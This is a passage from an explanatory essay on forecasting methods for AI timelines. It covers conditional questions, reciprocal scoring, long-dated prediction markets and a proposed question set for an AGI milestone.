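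The ninefold advantage rests on the ratings of only eight superforecasters. Their views differed widely, and the leading 2030 question ranked first in large part because of one person's strong opinion. The eight had also helped choose which of the 75 questions went forward, whereas the platform questions qualified mainly by popularity. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how the questions were selected, though McCaslin and colleagues found that the first round of ratings only weakly predicted the later ones.

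These results also concern extinction, so an organiser interested in another milestone has to repeat the exercise for that milestone. A superforecaster who is nearly sure that AGI will arrive and sees little danger in it would learn almost nothing about extinction from a question on machine intelligence, but someone forecasting AGI might learn a lot from the same question.

Even good questions may leave most of a disagreement in place. In the adversarial collaboration, participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Progress in many AI capabilities, a common subject on forecasting sites, did not seem to matter much to either side. Several questions together might narrow the gap further, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not know how correlated they were, so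 it couldn't estimate their combined effect.

All of these figures depend on what forecasters say they would believe later. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would, starting in 2030, when questions begin to settle.

### When the condition is a policy

Sarma and colleagues want conditional questions to help governments choose between policies, for instance by showing how timelines would change under different levels of investment. The answers are easy to misread. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of masks in the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments were more likely to require masks where many people were dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that mandates save lives.

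Governments are most likely to agree on a slowdown if AGI looks close. A forecaster who believes that any slowdown would delay AGI might therefore still give it a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 if there is a slowdown and 20% if there isn't. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. This separates the effect of the policy from the reasons for adopting it. But if the government doesn't adopt the policy, nobody will observe the answer, so the forecast can't be scored in the ordinary way.

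### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions that can't be settled for decades, if ever. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger rewards. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce honest answers because, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

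Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all of which settled within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to a reward for accuracy, a reward for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or a prize draw that ignored their answers. The two rewarded groups did about equally well on the main measure, the error of each person's central estimate, and both did better than the prize-draw group. On a measure that used each person's whole distribution, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the reward for accuracy, and the difference was statistically significant. The second result matters more for AI timelines, because so much of the disagreement about them is in the tails.

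Its main weakness is that skilled forecasters who share a bias can agree closely and still be far off. In a second study, two teams with excellent records forecast American deaths from Covid-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But in August 2020 their combined median forecast for that year's deaths was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

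When forecasters are rewarded for matching a group's forecasts, those who notice a bias in the group have a reason not to correct for it. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. A forecaster rewarded for matching them would have done best to report something close to 2.3%, even if they expected AI to win gold. After the Covid-19 study, seven of the 19 survey respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged about 15%.

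Forecasters also have a reason to leave out evidence that the other group may not have. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams would find most of it. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A large team doesn't help someone like Ben, who has the same facts as everybody else but interprets them differently. Forecasters might also coordinate with friends in the other group, or skip the research and guess what a typical answer would be. Keeping the teams anonymous and requiring written reasons makes both harder.

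Skill at predicting colleagues' views may also be weak evidence of who is right. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computers that could have conscious experiences, compared that skill with respondents' own beliefs. Only four of about 50 correlations were significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. Respondents who predicted their colleagues better tended to expect faster growth in digital minds, but the survey measured skill with just two questions.

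Reciprocal scoring is therefore most useful when applied to a second answer. An organiser can ask Ben for his own probability and, separately, for his prediction of the panel's median. The organiser then rewards him only for the second number, and readers can still see that he disagrees with the panel.

### Betting on 2050

A prediction market pays people for being right, which ought to discourage them from following the crowd, but a distant deadline ties up their money for decades. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 when AGI arrives, provided it does so by the end of 2050, and a "no" contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if it hasn't. A trader gives AGI the 40% chance implied by LEAP's medians and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Allowing for the wait, "yes" is worth about 25 cents to this trader and "no" about 23 cents. The trader will therefore buy "yes" below 25 cents, and will buy "no" only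 when "yes" costs more than 77 cents. A market price of 30 or 70 cents would give this trader no reason to correct it. For a two-year contract with the same 40% chance, that range would shrink to between 38 and 45 cents.

Paying interest on deposits would largely solve this problem, but it wouldn't help traders who expect AGI to change the economy so much that their winnings become worthless.

Traders can sell at a profit before 2050, but that profit depends on what other people come to believe. A long-dated market can therefore become a version of reciprocal scoring, with the same shared biases. Sites that award points don't tie up forecasters' money, but forecasters still find out late whether they were right. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which contains ten questions from the interview project, has an end date of 1 July 2100.

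### A question set for one milestone

No single question format solves the dilemma, but an organiser can combine several that use the same definition. The questions below use LEAP's definition of AGI. Every January, LEAP's panel or a named successor votes on whether a system meeting that definition existed by the end of the previous year and, if so, when the first one appeared. Forecasters answer all the questions at the end of 2026.

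| Question | What it reveals | When it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Will AGI exist before 2100? If so, by what years will it have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having arrived? | Doubt about whether, separately from views on when | On arrival, or in January 2100; the dates count only if AGI arrives |
| Will AGI exist by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2050? | How the probability builds up, and whether it levels off | "Yes" on arrival; "no" in the January after each deadline |
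| If AGI does not exist at the end of 2026, will it exist by the end of 2027? | The hazard for the coming year | January 2028 at the latest |
| What will be the longest 80% time horizon on METR's November 2026 task set, among models released by the end of 2027? | Expected progress on long software tasks | Spring 2028 |
| What will be the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2027? | Whether customers find AI worth paying for | Early 2028 |
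| Will AI pass the office test by the end of 2028? How likely is AGI by the end of 2040 if it does, and if it doesn't? | What the forecaster thinks a near milestone implies | The test in early 2029; AGI by 2040 on arrival, or in January 2041 |

The organiser should ask for 10%, 50% and 90% estimates for both measures, and name a second source for each measure in case the first stops publishing. Revenue complements the time horizon because LEAP's definition requires a product that is affordable as well as capable.

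Answers to three of the questions each imply a probability of AGI by 2040, so the organiser can check whether a person's answers are consistent. Ben gives a 40% chance of AGI before 2100 and puts all of that probability on dates up to 2040, which implies 40%. His answer on the date ladder is also 40%, as is the average of his two conditional answers. Someone whose three figures are 20%, 40% and 60% has misunderstood at least one question, and the organiser can ask them about it before any of the questions settle.

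AGI's absence will be weak evidence at first. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, an onlooker who initially trusted Ada and Ben equally should be only about 53% in favour of Ada's view. By then, the two measures will have shown whose expectations about AI's progress and sales were closer, though only on one date each. The conditional question will be useful in another way, because each forecaster has said in advance what the office test would mean.

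To use that commitment, the organiser has to ask Ben for his forecast again. LEAP already repeats some questions. In its spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to update their 2025 forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040. If AI passes the office test and nothing else important has changed, Ben should raise his forecast for 2040 to about 88%. If he still says 40%, he should have to explain what he has learned since 2026 that offsets the result, or admit that he overstated how much the test would change his forecast.
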